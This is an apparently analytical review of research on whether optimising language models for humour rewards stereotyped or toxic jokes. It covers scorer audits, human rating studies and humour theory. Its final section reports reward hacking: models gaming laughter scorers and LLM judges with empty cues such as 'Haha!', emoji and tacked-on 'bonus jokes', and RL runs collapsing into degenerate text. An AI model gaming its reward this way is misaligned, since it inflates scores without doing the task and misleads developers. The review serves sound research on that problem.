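The relevant comparison for predicting the effect of tuning is between harmful and harmless punchlines for the same set-up. Dogra and colleagues describe their analysis as implicitly matched in this way because every set-up received several punchlines. But they kept only the highest-scoring punchline before calculating the regressor's averages. For any one model, each set-up therefore contributes one joke at one level of harm, so the averages compare jokes from different set-ups.

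Popular topics that also invite stereotypes could then produce the link, as with the jokes about nationalities and kettles. The regressor may also have been trained on some of the set-ups used in the audit. Dogra and colleagues trained it on a random 80 per cent of the Reddit collection, and they do not mention excluding the audit's 10,000 set-ups. It could therefore have learned which set-ups came from popular jokes and given higher scores to new punchlines for them.

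Looking only at winners can hide a link between harm and humour scores as well as create one. Suppose the scores of harmful and harmless punchlines follow overlapping bell curves, with the harmful ones slightly higher on average. The difference among best-of-five winners is then a little under half the difference among all the punchlines, because the winners' scores are bunched near the top of the range. The true gap within set-ups could therefore be larger or smaller than the published one. The audit generated everything needed to measure the effect of selection directly, by comparing the harm rate of the winners with that of all five punchlines, but did not make this comparison.

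Dogra and colleagues separately sorted OLMo-2 13B's jokes by type of stereotype, and this breakdown gives a different result for stereotyping. They published the mean humour score for each type and how often the judge gave each label. The percentages below are calculated from those frequencies.

| Content of the joke | Share of jokes | Mean score from the upvote regressor | Share the judge labelled "Hilarious" |
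|---|---|---|---|
| Gender stereotype | 17.6% | 0.780 | 70% |
| Religion stereotype | 3.0% | 0.747 | 77% |
| Profession stereotype | 20.0% | 0.678 | 61% |
| Race stereotype | 8.8% | 0.612 | 77% |
| Mentions a group without a stereotype | 28.5% | 0.746 | 74% |
| Mentions no such group | 22.1% | 0.669 | 78% |

Dogra and colleagues point to the high average for gender stereotypes, and note that far more gender and profession stereotypes were rated "Hilarious" than "Not Funny". But "Hilarious" far outnumbers "Not Funny" in every row, including the jokes without stereotypes.

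On this breakdown, the regressor's average score, weighted by each row's share, is about 0.71 for jokes both with and without stereotypes. The judge labelled 76 per cent of the jokes without stereotypes "Hilarious", slightly more than the 68 per cent of those with stereotypes. But when the prompted detector assigned the levels, the same model showed the largest rise of the six, from 0.857 to 0.937.

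The two analyses probably differ in both the jokes and the labels. All the averages in the breakdown are well below those for the model's winning punchlines, which suggests that the breakdown covers all the completions. Its categories also look like those of the stereotype classifier rather than the prompted detector. A finding that disappears when the detector or sample changes is weak evidence that humour scorers reward stereotypes in general. They more plausibly reward some stereotypes and not others. The regressor gave its lowest average score to racial stereotypes, which a developer might well have expected to be the main problem.

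The two scorers agreed on toxicity, giving severely toxic jokes higher scores than harmless ones in every model. It is still unclear whether this holds within a set-up and whether the detector is reacting to grim subjects rather than toxicity.

### Why a stereotype might make a joke work

The incongruity theory of humour suggests how harmful content could raise the score without anybody enjoying the harm. *Uncertainty and Surprisal Jointly Deliver the Punchline* (Xie, Li and Pu, 2020) associates the theory with Kant and Schopenhauer and describes it as the view that people laugh when something violates an expectation. It also describes a later version by the linguist Victor Raskin, in which a joke must fit two opposed "scripts", or familiar ways of understanding a situation.

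In the joke about the Irish colleague, the first script is an office with high standards and the second is a pub. The listener has to find the second script quickly, and the stereotype of the drunken Irishman helps them do so. On this account, a stereotype is useful to a comic writer because the audience already knows it.

Two rival theories make harm more central to humour. The superiority theory, which goes back to Plato and Aristotle, treats laughter as scorn for other people's failings. The relief theory treats laughter as a release of tension, which would explain the appeal of taboo subjects. If either theory is right about a joke, removing the insult or the taboo would take away some of the pleasure.

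Xie and colleagues measured incongruity with two numbers that a language model can provide. At each position in the punchline, the model assigns a probability p(w) to every word w that might come next.

uncertainty = average over the punchline of −Σ p(w) log p(w)

surprisal = average over the punchline of −log p(the word that appears)

Uncertainty is high when many continuations are plausible. With natural logarithms, it is 0.7 if the model splits its probability equally between two words and 4.6 if it splits it equally among a hundred. Surprisal is high when the actual word was improbable. It is 0.7 for a word with a probability of one half and 4.6 for a word with a probability of one in a hundred.

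Xie and colleagues used GPT-2, an early language model, to calculate uncertainty and surprisal for 1,526 jokes and the same number of other texts. Jokes tended to have higher values, but the overlap was large. Neither measure is a useful humour scorer, since a classifier using uncertainty alone was right 57 per cent of the time, and one using surprisal alone 56 per cent, when guessing would give about 50.

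Part of the reason is that surprise needs a resolution to be funny. *Pun Generation with Surprise* (2019) therefore combined two conditions: a word must be unexpected in its immediate context, and it must connect to the wider sentence in a way that makes sense of it. Random words easily meet the first condition. Larson found that scrambled replies did as well as witty ones on his surprise test.

Dogra and colleagues applied Xie and colleagues' measures to jokes from their own models. They expected stereotypical and toxic punchlines to be less probable because they assumed safety training would have made models avoid them.

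Uncertainty rose from 2.74 in jokes without stereotypes to 2.91 in jokes with subtle ones and 2.93 in jokes with strong ones. Across the same levels, surprisal fell on average in the three OLMo models, from 2.83 to 2.79 to 2.76, but rose in the other three, from 2.65 to 2.73 to 2.75. With toxicity, both measures peaked at the middle level. Uncertainty rose from 2.75 to 3.12 and then fell to 2.94, while surprisal rose from 2.63 to 3.19 and then fell to 2.81.

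Dogra and colleagues interpret the higher uncertainty as a sign that harmful cues open up more possible punchlines. They take the lower surprisal in the OLMo models to mean that stereotypes are built into what those models have learned about humour. The evidence for the second claim is weak. A fall in surprisal from 2.83 to 2.76 means that the typical probability of a word rose only from about 5.9 to 6.3 per cent. Nor did every model in the family show a fall, since surprisal in OLMo-2 13B was 2.65 without stereotypes and 2.66 with strong ones.

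The measurements may also not reflect the probabilities the models used when writing the jokes. A model mostly picks words it considers likely, so the average surprisal of its punchlines should not exceed its uncertainty. For OLMo-2 7B, however, surprisal on jokes without stereotypes was 2.99, while uncertainty was only 2.35. The calculation probably left out the instruction to complete a joke, which would change the probabilities.

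Dogra and colleagues acknowledge that stereotypes may be predictable in any kind of text, and that checking this would require a comparison with non-humorous writing. They also relate both measures to harm but not to the humour scores. Incongruity therefore remains a plausible explanation of why stereotypes help a joke, but nobody has yet linked it to what the scorers reward.

### Comedian personas

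For the comedian test, Dogra and colleagues told each model to speak exactly like a given performer, copying the performer's style and vocabulary. The 50 performers ranged from Lucille Ball and Bob Hope to Richard Pryor, Don Rickles and Sarah Silverman.

The stereotype classifier flagged 59.1 per cent of the resulting jokes, up from 54.9 per cent, but the prompted detector's rate barely changed, from 57.8 to 58.7 per cent. Toxicity rose by nearly five percentage points on both measures, from 70.9 to 75.8 per cent with the classifier and from 34.6 to 39.3 per cent with the prompted detector.

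The effect varied considerably between models. By the prompted detector's count, the share of Mistral Small's outputs that were toxic rose from 28.5 to 41.0 per cent, which accounts for nearly half of the average increase, while Llama 3.1's share changed by less than one point. OLMo-2 13B's outputs became more toxic but less stereotypical.

A persona changes what a model writes even when no score is involved, so these results are not evidence of coupling. A model that imitates Don Rickles will insult people because he did. Dogra and colleagues accept that some of the rise may come from the comedians' own material. They don't give figures for individual performers, which would show whether the models also became harsher when imitating gentle ones. Combining a persona with selection for humour is still a practical risk, because a developer who adds a comedian's persona first starts from a higher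 rate of toxicity.

### The human check on satire

Automatic scorers can be wrong about what people find funny, so Dogra and colleagues also looked at headlines that people had rated. These came from *Getting Serious about Humor* (Horvitz, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Horvitz and colleagues took headlines from *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper, that players of a game had edited to read like real news, and asked language models to turn them back into satire. Three annotators from a group of ten American university students judged each result, and the majority decided its label.

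Dogra and colleagues ran their harm detector over the headlines. It flagged 20.5 per cent of GPT-4's funny attempts as stereotypical, compared with 9.1 per cent of its unfunny ones. GPT-3.5 and Mistral-Instruct showed smaller differences in the same direction. This is the only part of the audit that connects harm to whether people found the text funny. In the abstract, Dogra and colleagues report that stereotypes appeared up to 10 per cent more often in humour that people found funny.

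The percentages seem to be based on very few headlines. Horvitz and colleagues had people rate 100 headlines per model, and the published figures for GPT-4 are consistent with 8 stereotypical headlines out of 39 funny ones and 5 out of 55 unfunny ones. If the detector had missed three of those eight, most of the difference between funny and unfunny headlines would be gone.

The same reconstruction for all three models gives 25 stereotypical headlines among 117 funny ones (21 per cent) and 21 among 158 unfunny ones (13 per cent). If funny and unfunny headlines were equally likely to be stereotypical, a difference at least this large would still occur about 7 or 8 per cent of the time. That figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because it treats the headlines as independent when the three models worked from largely the same originals. The result is suggestive, but a larger sample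 could easily overturn it.

The check finds almost no difference in toxicity between funny and unfunny headlines. In the reconstructed counts, the detector flagged 85 per cent of the funny headlines and 84 per cent of the unfunny ones. It had already flagged about 82 per cent of the serious originals, so the rate could not rise much even if the satire added toxicity. This is unfortunate because the automatic scorers gave a clearer signal for toxicity.

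Turning serious headlines into satire increased stereotyping, from about 9 per cent of the originals to between 14 and 18 per cent of the satirical versions, depending on the model. This indicates that models use more stereotypes when they try to be funny, since the comparison covers every headline, including those that weren't funny. The annotators found between a third and a little over half of the models' headlines at least slightly funny, compared with 68 per cent of genuine *Onion* headlines.

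### From correlation to cause

Dogra and colleagues found that models write harmful jokes and scorers reward them, which they describe as a "bias amplification loop". They did not run such a loop, since they neither trained a model on the scores nor fed the winning jokes back. The strongest selection in their audit was the best of five, which is too few to include many rare punchlines. Audits of this kind can measure the conditions for amplification, but measuring how large it becomes requires training experiments.

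They also suggest that the stereotype itself raises the score, because the set-ups are held fixed. Even a properly matched comparison would not show this, because two punchlines for the same set-up can also differ in other ways, for example in length, wordplay or swearing. If a model's best puns happen to rely on stereotypes, the stereotyped punchlines will score higher because they are better puns.

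A more direct test would change only the stereotype in a joke. Deleting "Irish" from the joke about the office bar removes the ethnic stereotype but keeps the pun and the punchline. If the score drops, the scorer was rewarding the stereotype.

Horvitz and colleagues made similar edits, but removed the humour instead of the harm. They had GPT-4 rewrite humorous tweets, written in a mixture of English and Hindi, so that they were no longer funny, and bilingual annotators checked the results. A humour classifier trained on unedited tweets labelled only 23 per cent of the edited ones as unfunny, so it must have been relying on topics and turns of phrase that tend to accompany jokes.

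If an upvote regressor has the same weakness, it could reward the subjects and vocabulary of popular Reddit jokes whether or not the punchline works. Nationality is one of those subjects. In Weller and Seppi's count, "American" and "Mexican" were among the three most mentioned names on the forum in every year from 2011 to 2015. Frequent mention does not imply a high score, though, and Weller and Seppi did not compare the upvotes of jokes about different groups.

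A preference peculiar to Reddit cannot easily explain all of the bias towards toxic jokes, because the prompted judge, which was not trained to predict upvotes, also favoured them. But the two scorers are not fully independent, because large language models learn from internet text, in which Reddit humour is well represented.

### Asking for funnier pictures

Image generators provide a comparison that involves no humour scorer. In *Humor as a window into generative AI bias*, Saumure, De Freitas and Puntoni (2025) tested what happens when someone asks an image generator to make a picture "funnier". PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports that the idea came from watching ChatGPT change a white man driving a car into an obese man in oversized glasses.

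Two research assistants who did not know the hypothesis entered 150 descriptions of everyday activities into ChatGPT combined with the image generator DALL-E. They then asked for a funnier version of each image. Repeating the process gave 600 images in total. The researchers recorded the race, gender, age, body weight and visual impairment of the people shown.

The funnier versions contained more stereotypical portrayals of older people, people with high body weight and people with impaired vision, but women and racial minorities appeared less often. The researchers had expected racial and gender biases to grow. Saumure's explanation is that developers have worked much harder to correct biases about race and gender than those about age, weight and disability. The change seemed to come mainly from DALL-E, not from the written descriptions that ChatGPT passed to it.

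Only 9.8 per cent of the original images featured women, and asking for humour reduced their representation further. Because this also left fewer opportunities for a sexist joke, an auditor who counted only racial and gender stereotypes might have mistaken the change for an improvement.

The study covered one system and changed an instruction rather than optimising a score, so it cannot show coupling in the sense used for the joke scorers. It does show that pushing a system towards humour can affect different groups in opposite directions. OLMo-2 13B's jokes were similarly uneven, with gender stereotypes scoring above average and racial ones well below. A harm rate that pools all kinds of stereotype can stay the same while the groups targeted change.

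## What people's ratings say about offensive jokes

If people find toxic jokes funnier, as automatic scorers' ratings imply, a more accurate humour scorer may not weaken the link between humour and toxicity. To test this, researchers need people to rate the same jokes for both funniness and offence.

### The HaHackathon ratings

HaHackathon, a 2021 competition to build programs that detect humour and offence, produced a large set of ratings for both. *Don't Take it Personally* (Meaney, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) analyses them. The 1,821 annotators were American native speakers of English aged 18 to 70, and each of the 10,000 texts received about 20 ratings. Of these texts, 8,000 came from Twitter, including some from serious accounts, and 2,000 came from a collection of short jokes. Half of the jokes from the collection made fun of a common target of online hate speech, such as women or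 a religious minority, and the other half only mentioned one.

Annotators first decided whether a text was an attempt at humour. If so, they rated how funny it was from 1 to 5 and answered two questions about offence. General offence meant that the text targeted people for belonging to a group or would offend many readers. Personal offence meant that it hurt the annotator, either directly or on someone else's behalf.

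Without the serious texts, 121,622 ratings of 6,918 texts remained. Funniness correlated at −0.13 with general offence and −0.19 with personal offence, so the more offensive jokes tended to be rated slightly less funny. The correlations from Dogra and colleagues' prompted judge were about the same size but positive. Squaring the HaHackathon correlations suggests that offence accounts for only 2 to 4 per cent of the variation in funniness.

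People may take less offence at a joke they enjoy, so even this weak link does not show that an insult makes a joke less funny. In *Uncover the Offensive Side of Disparagement Humor* (Bartolo, Ballotta and colleagues, 2021), 30 volunteers read short texts with different endings. They found disparaging jokes both funny and offensive, but less offensive than inappropriate remarks that weren't funny. If humour makes an insult seem less offensive, funnier jokes will get lower offence ratings even when their content is just as harsh.

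Meaney and colleagues also do not state whether they correlated individual ratings or each joke's average ratings. Individual ratings can produce a negative correlation because people offended by a joke rate it less funny than everyone else does. The joke could still have a high average humour rating if the others enjoyed it enough, and a scorer trained on averages would then reward it.

In two smaller experiments, people also rated aggressive humour no funnier than other humour. In *Funny or Angry?*, 24 people judged stories during brain scans and rated aggressive humour 69 out of 100 for funniness and other humour 77. In *Neural Correlates of Hostile Jokes*, 25 people gave hostile and non-hostile jokes nearly equal ratings, 2.74 and 2.81 on a four-point scale.

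A test of coupling requires comparing several punchlines for the same set-up, which none of these studies did. Their averages also do not show whether many of the funniest jokes are offensive.

### Differences by gender and age

Men's humour ratings had almost no relationship with general offence and fell only when a joke offended them personally. Women's ratings fell with both kinds of offence, and more steeply. The link between offence and lower humour ratings grew stronger with age and was strongest among annotators aged 56 to 70.

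Men's and women's ratings typically differed little. When Meaney and colleagues compared the two sexes' average ratings of the same text, men gave the higher humour rating in 53 per cent of cases and the higher rating for personal offence in 41 per cent.

Women and men disagreed sharply on some jokes. One joke puns on "blind" as a verb and an adjective, so that helping blind children turns into helping to blind them. Women gave it 1.3 for funniness and 2.2 for general offence, while men gave it 2.0 and 0.17. The pattern was reversed for a joke about two condoms passing a gay bar, which women gave 2.6 for funniness and 0.85 for offence, and men gave 1.6 and 2.4. In both cases, the less offended group found the joke funnier. Meaney and colleagues picked these examples from the texts with the largest disagreements, so they are not typical.

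Other research supports only part of this. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) found that people over 60 rated Reddit comments as more offensive than middle-aged people did. Black participants also gave higher ratings than every other racial group, a difference that Meaney and colleagues did not examine. Barrick, Hutchinson and Deckers (1990) asked 154 young and elderly people to rate cartoons for pain and funniness, and found no significant age differences. Men's ratings again showed no relationship between pain and funniness, but women found moderately painful cartoons funnier than mildly or very painful ones.

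### Why people and automatic scorers may disagree

A humour scorer may overrate offensive jokes if it learns to treat offensive content as a sign that a text is a joke. *This joke is [MASK]* (2022) traced which training examples had the most influence on a program that distinguishes jokes from other texts. For humorous texts, the ten most influential examples had an average offence score of 1.39 with one training method and 1.02 with another, compared with 0.64 for all the training examples. For serious texts, the most influential examples were less offensive than average. The program only detected jokes and did not rate them.

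Harm detectors and human ratings also measure different things. According to *UPB at SemEval-2021 Task 7* (2021), an entry in the HaHackathon competition, annotators rated 42 per cent of the texts as not offensive at all. Three quarters of the offensive texts scored 1.55 out of 5 or less. Yet *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* used automatic labels on the same collection and classed 4,143 of the 10,000 texts as disparagement humour, which belittles people through stereotypes. Many jokes that a detector would flag therefore probably caused readers little offence. Funniness could be positively linked to a detector's scores and negatively linked to offence ratings without either measure being wrong.

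The jokes also differed, because Dogra and colleagues scored everything their models wrote, whereas people had chosen to publish the jokes in HaHackathon. If people post only jokes that are witty or outrageous, wit and outrage will be negatively correlated among the posted jokes, even if they are unrelated among all the jokes people think of. A model's unfiltered output would not have this bias.

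Another likely reason is that the audiences differ. Voters on Reddit's jokes forum choose to read it, and people who dislike its humour can leave. HaHackathon's organisers recruited annotators across four age groups, who had to rate whatever text they were given.

### How combining audiences changes the result

Suppose a model can write a harmful and a harmless punchline for the same set-up. Both groups of raters give the harmless one 3 out of 5, but group A gives the harmful one 4 and group B gives it 1.5. The harmful punchline's average rating then depends on the proportion of raters from each group.

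| Share of raters from group A | Mean rating of the harmful punchline | Mean rating of the harmless punchline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| 50% | 2.75 | 3.0 | −0.25 |
| 60% | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 80% | 3.5 | 3.0 | +0.5 |

A perfectly accurate scorer would rate the harmless punchline higher if it learned from an evenly mixed panel, and the harmful one higher if it learned from a forum where 80 per cent of voters belonged to group A. If group A made up 60 per cent of voters, the average ratings would be equal, as if harm made no difference to anyone, even though every rater had a clear preference.

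Votes and ratings can favour different jokes even with the same audience. Suppose people upvote any joke they would rate 4 or higher and ignore the rest. In an audience split evenly between groups A and B, everyone in group A upvotes the harmful punchline and nobody upvotes the harmless one, so the harmful punchline wins despite its lower average rating. Downvotes from group B could correct this, but only if people who dislike a joke bother to vote.

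Combining ratings can also create a link that no individual rater shows. Suppose one group gives every joke 3 for funniness and 1 for offence, while another gives every joke 2 for funniness and 3 for offence. Nobody rates offensive jokes as less funny, but the combined ratings have a perfect negative correlation. Some of the overall HaHackathon correlation may arise this way, because women tended to give lower humour ratings and higher offence ratings than men. But that difference cannot explain why the link also appeared within women's ratings but not within men's ratings of general offence.

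### When a violation is funny

Benign violation theory, a psychological account of humour, predicts that how funny a joke seems will depend on the audience. In *Benign Violations*, McGraw and Warren (2010) argue that people find something funny when they see it as wrong or threatening and, at the same time, as harmless or acceptable. A violation might seem benign because another norm permits it, because the person is only weakly committed to the norm it breaks, or because it feels distant.

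Five experiments tested this. In the first, 66 people read about odd moral violations, such as a man snorting his dead father's ashes after being told to do whatever he likes with them. They reported laughing at 44 per cent of the violations, compared with 5 per cent of matched stories with no violation. In the second, a research assistant watched people as they read about the ashes. Those who said they could see the act as both wrong and not wrong smiled or laughed 44 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent of the others.

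In the third experiment, undergraduates read about a man's sexual contact with a kitten that either purred (the harmless version) or whined (the harmful version). Nearly all of them found both versions disgusting, but 61 per cent found the harmless version amusing, compared with 28 per cent for the harmful one. With 36 participants, those percentages represent 11 people and 5 people.

In the fourth experiment, students read about a church that raffled off a large car to attract members. Churchgoers and non-churchgoers were about equally likely to feel disgust, but 92 per cent of the non-churchgoers also felt amused, compared with 62 per cent of the churchgoers. The story was therefore more likely to amuse students who were less committed to the norm it broke.

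This pattern fits the HaHackathon result for men, who enjoyed a joke less when it hurt them personally but not when they only thought it would offend others. It also fits earlier findings, summarised in *Scrutinizing sexism in comedy*, that women who identify more strongly with their gender react more negatively to sexist jokes. *Does a stronger moral identity lead to a more reserved sense of humor?* describes an experiment by Yam and colleagues in which prompting people to think of themselves as moral made them find jokes with moral violations less funny, but did not change how funny they found other jokes.

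If the theory is right, tuning a model to amuse one audience will favour jokes about people outside it. Adding some of those people to the rating panel would lower those jokes' average scores, but only slightly if they were a small minority.

The theory also helps to explain why studies disagree about aggressive humour. *You Must Be Joking!* explains that violations aren't funny if they are too mild or too severe. Funniness should therefore rise and then fall as jokes become more offensive, so the correlation will depend on how offensive the jokes in a study are. In 1983 McCauley and colleagues found positive correlations of 0.49 to 0.90 between the aggressiveness and funniness of magazine cartoons, according to the abstract in Mind Hacks' *Laugh, I almost died* (2009). Magazine editors would probably have rejected the harshest cartoons, whereas HaHackathon's organisers deliberately included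 jokes about targets of hate speech. Women's ratings of painful cartoons rose and then fell as the theory predicts, but men's ratings showed no relationship.

*Finding Humor in Distant Tragedies and Close Mishaps* (McGraw, Warren and colleagues, 2012) reported from five more studies that severe violations are funnier when they are distant and mild ones when they are close. A cruel joke might therefore amuse a stranger and appal the person it describes.

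The evidence that violations are funnier than harmless stories is stronger than the evidence that commitment or distance changes the effect. Westwood repeated the basic comparison with 204 students in *What makes things funny?*, a student thesis from the University of Cape Town. She criticised the original study for relying on reported laughter and for using a statistical method that does not suit yes-or-no answers. She asked about amusement and scored it in three ways, and violations were still clearly funnier. She did not test the effect of commitment or distance.

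The effect of distance is the least secure finding. In their fifth experiment, McGraw and Warren had students plot two points either far apart or close together on a graph, a task meant to make them feel far from or near to a violation in a story they read next. The violation amused 73 per cent of those who plotted distant points and 39 per cent of those who plotted close ones. A related theory holds that distance makes people think more abstractly. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) repeated 20 published studies of that theory with larger samples, and 19 failed to replicate. The audit did not test humour, and *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a response to an earlier failed replication, argues that other large studies support the theory. Still, the failed replications are a reason for caution about McGraw and Warren's result, which came from a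 few dozen students.

### Jokes that harm without offending

An audience's offence ratings can miss harm to people outside it. Ford and Ferguson (2004), in *Social Consequences of Disparagement Humor*, proposed that jokes belittling a group make discrimination against it seem more acceptable, particularly to people who are already prejudiced. According to their prejudiced norm theory, such a joke puts listeners in an uncritical frame of mind and, unless they reject it, signals to them that the people around them tolerate prejudice.

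In The Conversation's *Q: Why did the woman cross the road?*, one of the theory's developers describes experiments on men with high levels of hostile sexism, or antagonism towards women. These men reported more tolerance of gender harassment at work after exposure to sexist jokes than after neutral ones. In another study, such men recommended larger funding cuts to a women's organisation after watching sexist comedy.

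A 2013 study by Thomae and Viki reported that reading sexist jokes made men high in hostile sexism more willing to commit rape in hypothetical situations. McLatchie and Thomae (2023), in *Sexist jokes don't appear to increase rape proclivity*, repeated the study twice with 530 men in total, after publicly registering their methods and predictions, and found no such effect either time. The combined data, including the original study, were about 25 times as probable if the effect did not exist as if it did. The replications did not test the milder effects on tolerance and funding, so they weaken the case for prejudiced norm theory without refuting it.

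The men rated the sexist and neutral jokes as about equally funny, at 3.97 and 3.81 out of 7 in the first replication and 4.22 and 3.98 in the second. This shows that one set of jokes can be more sexist than another without being less funny to the men who read it. The ratings are not evidence about sexist jokes in general, because researchers had chosen these jokes to be equally funny.

If prejudiced norm theory holds, a funnier sexist joke could do more harm because more listeners would accept it in the spirit of fun. The listeners most affected would be among the least likely to rate it offensive. A negative correlation between ratings of offence and funniness is therefore poor evidence that tuning a model for humour is safe.

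### People's ratings of machine-written jokes

The most direct evidence would come from people rating how funny and how offensive they find several machine-written punchlines to the same set-up. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have collected such ratings. Researchers have mostly asked whether machines are funny. Live Science's *AI creates better and funnier memes than people, study shows* describes a 2025 experiment in which 98 people rated memes for humour, creativity and shareability, but not offence. Memes by GPT-4o had the highest average scores, although humans made the funniest individual memes.

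*Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (2025) studied Oogiri, a Japanese game in which players improvise funny answers to a prompt. People rated the answers on six scales, including empathy and overall funniness, but not offence. They rated the models' answers below middling human ones, whereas language models acting as judges rated the same answers as highly as the best human ones. This is another reason not to treat a prompted judge's high ratings of toxic jokes as evidence that people find them funny.

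People also disagree with one another. In *HumorGen* (2026), three evaluators compared 60 pairs of machine-written jokes based on headlines and all agreed on only 31.7 per cent of them, when chance alone would give 25 per cent. A study of coupling would therefore need many raters per joke to measure a small difference in funniness. In *HumorGen*'s analysis of the losing jokes, only 0.5 per cent were labelled offensive, which could mean that jokes rarely lost because they were offensive or that the models wrote few offensive jokes.

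New Atlas, a technology news site, reported on a 2024 study in which ChatGPT 3.5 outperformed between 63 and 87 per cent of human participants, depending on the type of joke. It did especially well at roasts, which surprised the researchers because it had been trained to avoid offensive speech. The study shows that a model can do well at an aggressive kind of humour, but not that its harsher roasts were funnier than its milder ones.

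*CleanComedy* (2024) had five volunteers rate how funny each joke was and say whether they found it inappropriate, for 1,000 jokes in each of two languages. But the project aimed to build a collection of friendly humour, so its jokes probably cover too narrow a range of offensiveness to show what happens when a model can get laughs by being cruel.

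## Training experiments with humour as the reward

Audits and ratings give only indirect evidence of what tuning for humour would do. Several projects have trained models to be funnier or used a humour scorer to choose their output, but none appears to have published harm rates from before and after the change. Their results show how humour scores respond to optimisation, including how a score can rise without the output becoming funnier or crueller.

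### Training on predicted laughter

Larson wanted a model that could be good-humoured in ordinary conversation, for example by noticing an absurd detail or responding to teasing. He trained Alibaba's open model Qwen3-30B-A3B in simulated chats with a second model about a shared office task, such as sorting a supply closet or debugging a spreadsheet. At scheduled moments the second model teased, joked, complained or swore in frustration. The trained model's instructions were to reply naturally in one or two sentences, and they did not mention humour.

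The reward combined predicted laughter with scores for staying on topic and for not repeating earlier replies, and it penalised formatting faults such as stray Chinese characters. Laughter had 30 per cent of the weight in the first of three runs and 60 per cent in the other two. The second and third runs each started from the model the previous run had produced.

To compare the trained models with the original, Larson used a different formula:

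combined score = on-topic share × (1 − repetition) × (1 + 0.5 × laughter score) × format check

The format check is 1 if every reply passes and 0 otherwise, so a single failed reply reduces the whole conversation's score to zero. Laughter can raise the score by only half, even when it is certain. Larson set targets before each run and tested the models on conversations they had not trained on.

| Test | Conversations per model | Rise in combined score | Rise in laughter score |
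|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 500 | 0.0593 | Almost none |
| Second run | 1,000 | 0.0257 | 0.0032 |
| Third run | 1,000 | 0.0903 | 0.0092 |
| Third run, first repeat test | 1,000 | 0.0951 | 0.0148 |
| Third run, second repeat test | 1,000 | 0.1092 | 0.0086 |

The third run easily passed its target of 0.02 for the combined score but missed its target of 0.015 for laughter. Both repeat tests also missed the laughter target, one by only 0.0002. On Larson's logarithmic scale, a rise of 0.0092 makes a laugh about 18 per cent more likely after a typical reply, while the target rise of 0.015 would have made it about 32 per cent more likely.

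Laughter directly accounts for only about 0.005 of the 0.09 rise in the combined score, because it has half weight in the formula. Conversations that scored zero fell from 184 to 110 per 1,000, which would explain roughly two thirds of the rise. The model had mostly learned to avoid faults. Larson did not ask people to rate the conversations, and he does not claim that they would find the trained model funnier.

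### Shortcuts in the laughter score

Larson also edited replies by hand to see what would raise the score. Adding "Haha!" had a nearly 600-fold effect, or 6.36 nats (units of the natural logarithm). If the model had added it to every reply, its laughter score from an unprotected scorer would have risen by about 0.35, nearly 40 times the gain from the third run.

Laughter from the partner raised the score of the trained model's next reply by 0.102, which may have made humour harder to learn. Training compared conversations in groups of eight. Within these groups, the partner's laughter predicted the laughter score better than any other feature Larson measured, while features of the trained model's own replies explained only about 1 per cent of the variation. Training therefore partly rewarded the model for its partner's chance laughter. The partner's laughter cannot fully explain the difficulty,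 because the third run removed it before scoring and still missed its target.

The surprise test may have handled scrambled replies poorly because it used embeddings, lists of numbers that summarise a text's meaning and may change little when the words change order. Larson added a fluency check, which perfectly separated the scrambled replies from the real ones in his sample. But the combined test also rejected some witty replies and failed further checks, so he never used it in training.

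Removing both speakers' laughter before scoring worked better. In 500 test contexts, it reduced the effect of eight cues, including "lol" and "hahaha", on the log-probability of a laugh from 5.3–7.5 nats to almost nothing. Three emoji and the emoticon "xD" still added 4.4 to 5.6 nats, making a laugh roughly 80 to 270 times as probable, and "(laughs)" still added about 2 nats. With the original scorer, even "Nice!" more than tripled the probability of a laugh, and a filter that removes only laughter would not catch it.

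Larson found these weaknesses himself and did not show that the trained model had learned to exploit any of them. In about 150,000 replies, the most common of the four cues the filter missed appeared at most 15 times per 16,000, and the others at most twice. The share of replies containing recognisable laughter rose only slightly in the third run, from 5.4 to 6.0 per cent.

The model may have used these cues too rarely to learn that they raised its reward. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) links exploitation of an automatic judge to how often a model already produces text that the judge wrongly rewards. If a model gave a misleading answer 4 per cent of the time and the judge accepted it 10 per cent of the time, the model would receive about one undeserved reward per training step in that paper's set-up, or 300 over a full run. With roughly that many undeserved rewards, a model learned to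 exploit a deliberately weakened judge. Larson analysed 12,800 ten-reply conversations from training. At two uses per 16,000 replies, "xD" would appear only about 16 times in them, and each use would affect only one of the ten replies that determined the reward.

### Training that did find empty cues

Qwen3-8B, a smaller model from the same family, did learn shortcuts in an informal experiment described in *Generating the funniest joke with RL according to GPT-4.1*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong. It wrote jokes, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored them. When GPT-4.1 rated only funniness, from 1 to 5, Qwen repeated classic jokes. When the instructions also rewarded originality, Qwen wrote absurd scenarios and added "bonus jokes" at the end, which GPT-4.1 rated highly. The scores rose, but the experimenter found the jokes much less funny than GPT-4.1's scores implied. A later version tended to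 write jokes about people being scammed by the devil. The post gives no independent ratings, so the only evidence that the jokes were poor is the opinion of the experimenter and some commenters.

A model can still learn to exploit a scorer trained on human ratings. In his master's thesis, *Generating humor with information-theoretic reward signals*, Lange (2026) trained a reward model on people's ratings of captions from the *New Yorker* cartoon contest and combined it with a score that balanced surprise against relevance. Some reinforcement-learning runs collapsed into degenerate text that exploited the reward. The others produced captions no funnier than those of a model only fine-tuned on good human captions.

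In 920 ranking judgements, people strongly preferred captions written by humans and did not rate the reinforcement-learning captions above the fine-tuned model's. Lange concluded that the scorers responded to incongruity, whether or not the caption resolved it, and to surface features such as tone. In one contest, the reward model scored a generic joke about dermatology above "Pachydermatologists", the caption that people had rated higher.

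### Selecting jokes without a live reward

*HumorGen* scored all its jokes before training began. Two large models wrote the jokes, 24 for each of 1,200 prompts, with four in each of six comic personas, including a neurotic, a cynic, an optimist and a punster. A prompted judge, Llama-3.3-70B, ranked the jokes by comparing them in pairs. The researchers then fine-tuned a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model on the top ten for each prompt.

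On 400 new prompts, the same judge gave the fine-tuned model an Elo rating of 1,128 and the original 643, which implies that the fine-tuned model would win about 94 per cent of comparisons. A second judge also rated it far higher, at 1,132 against 703. The human evidence is weaker. On the 60 pairs that three people also compared, the main judge agreed with the majority 58.3 per cent of the time, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in eight.

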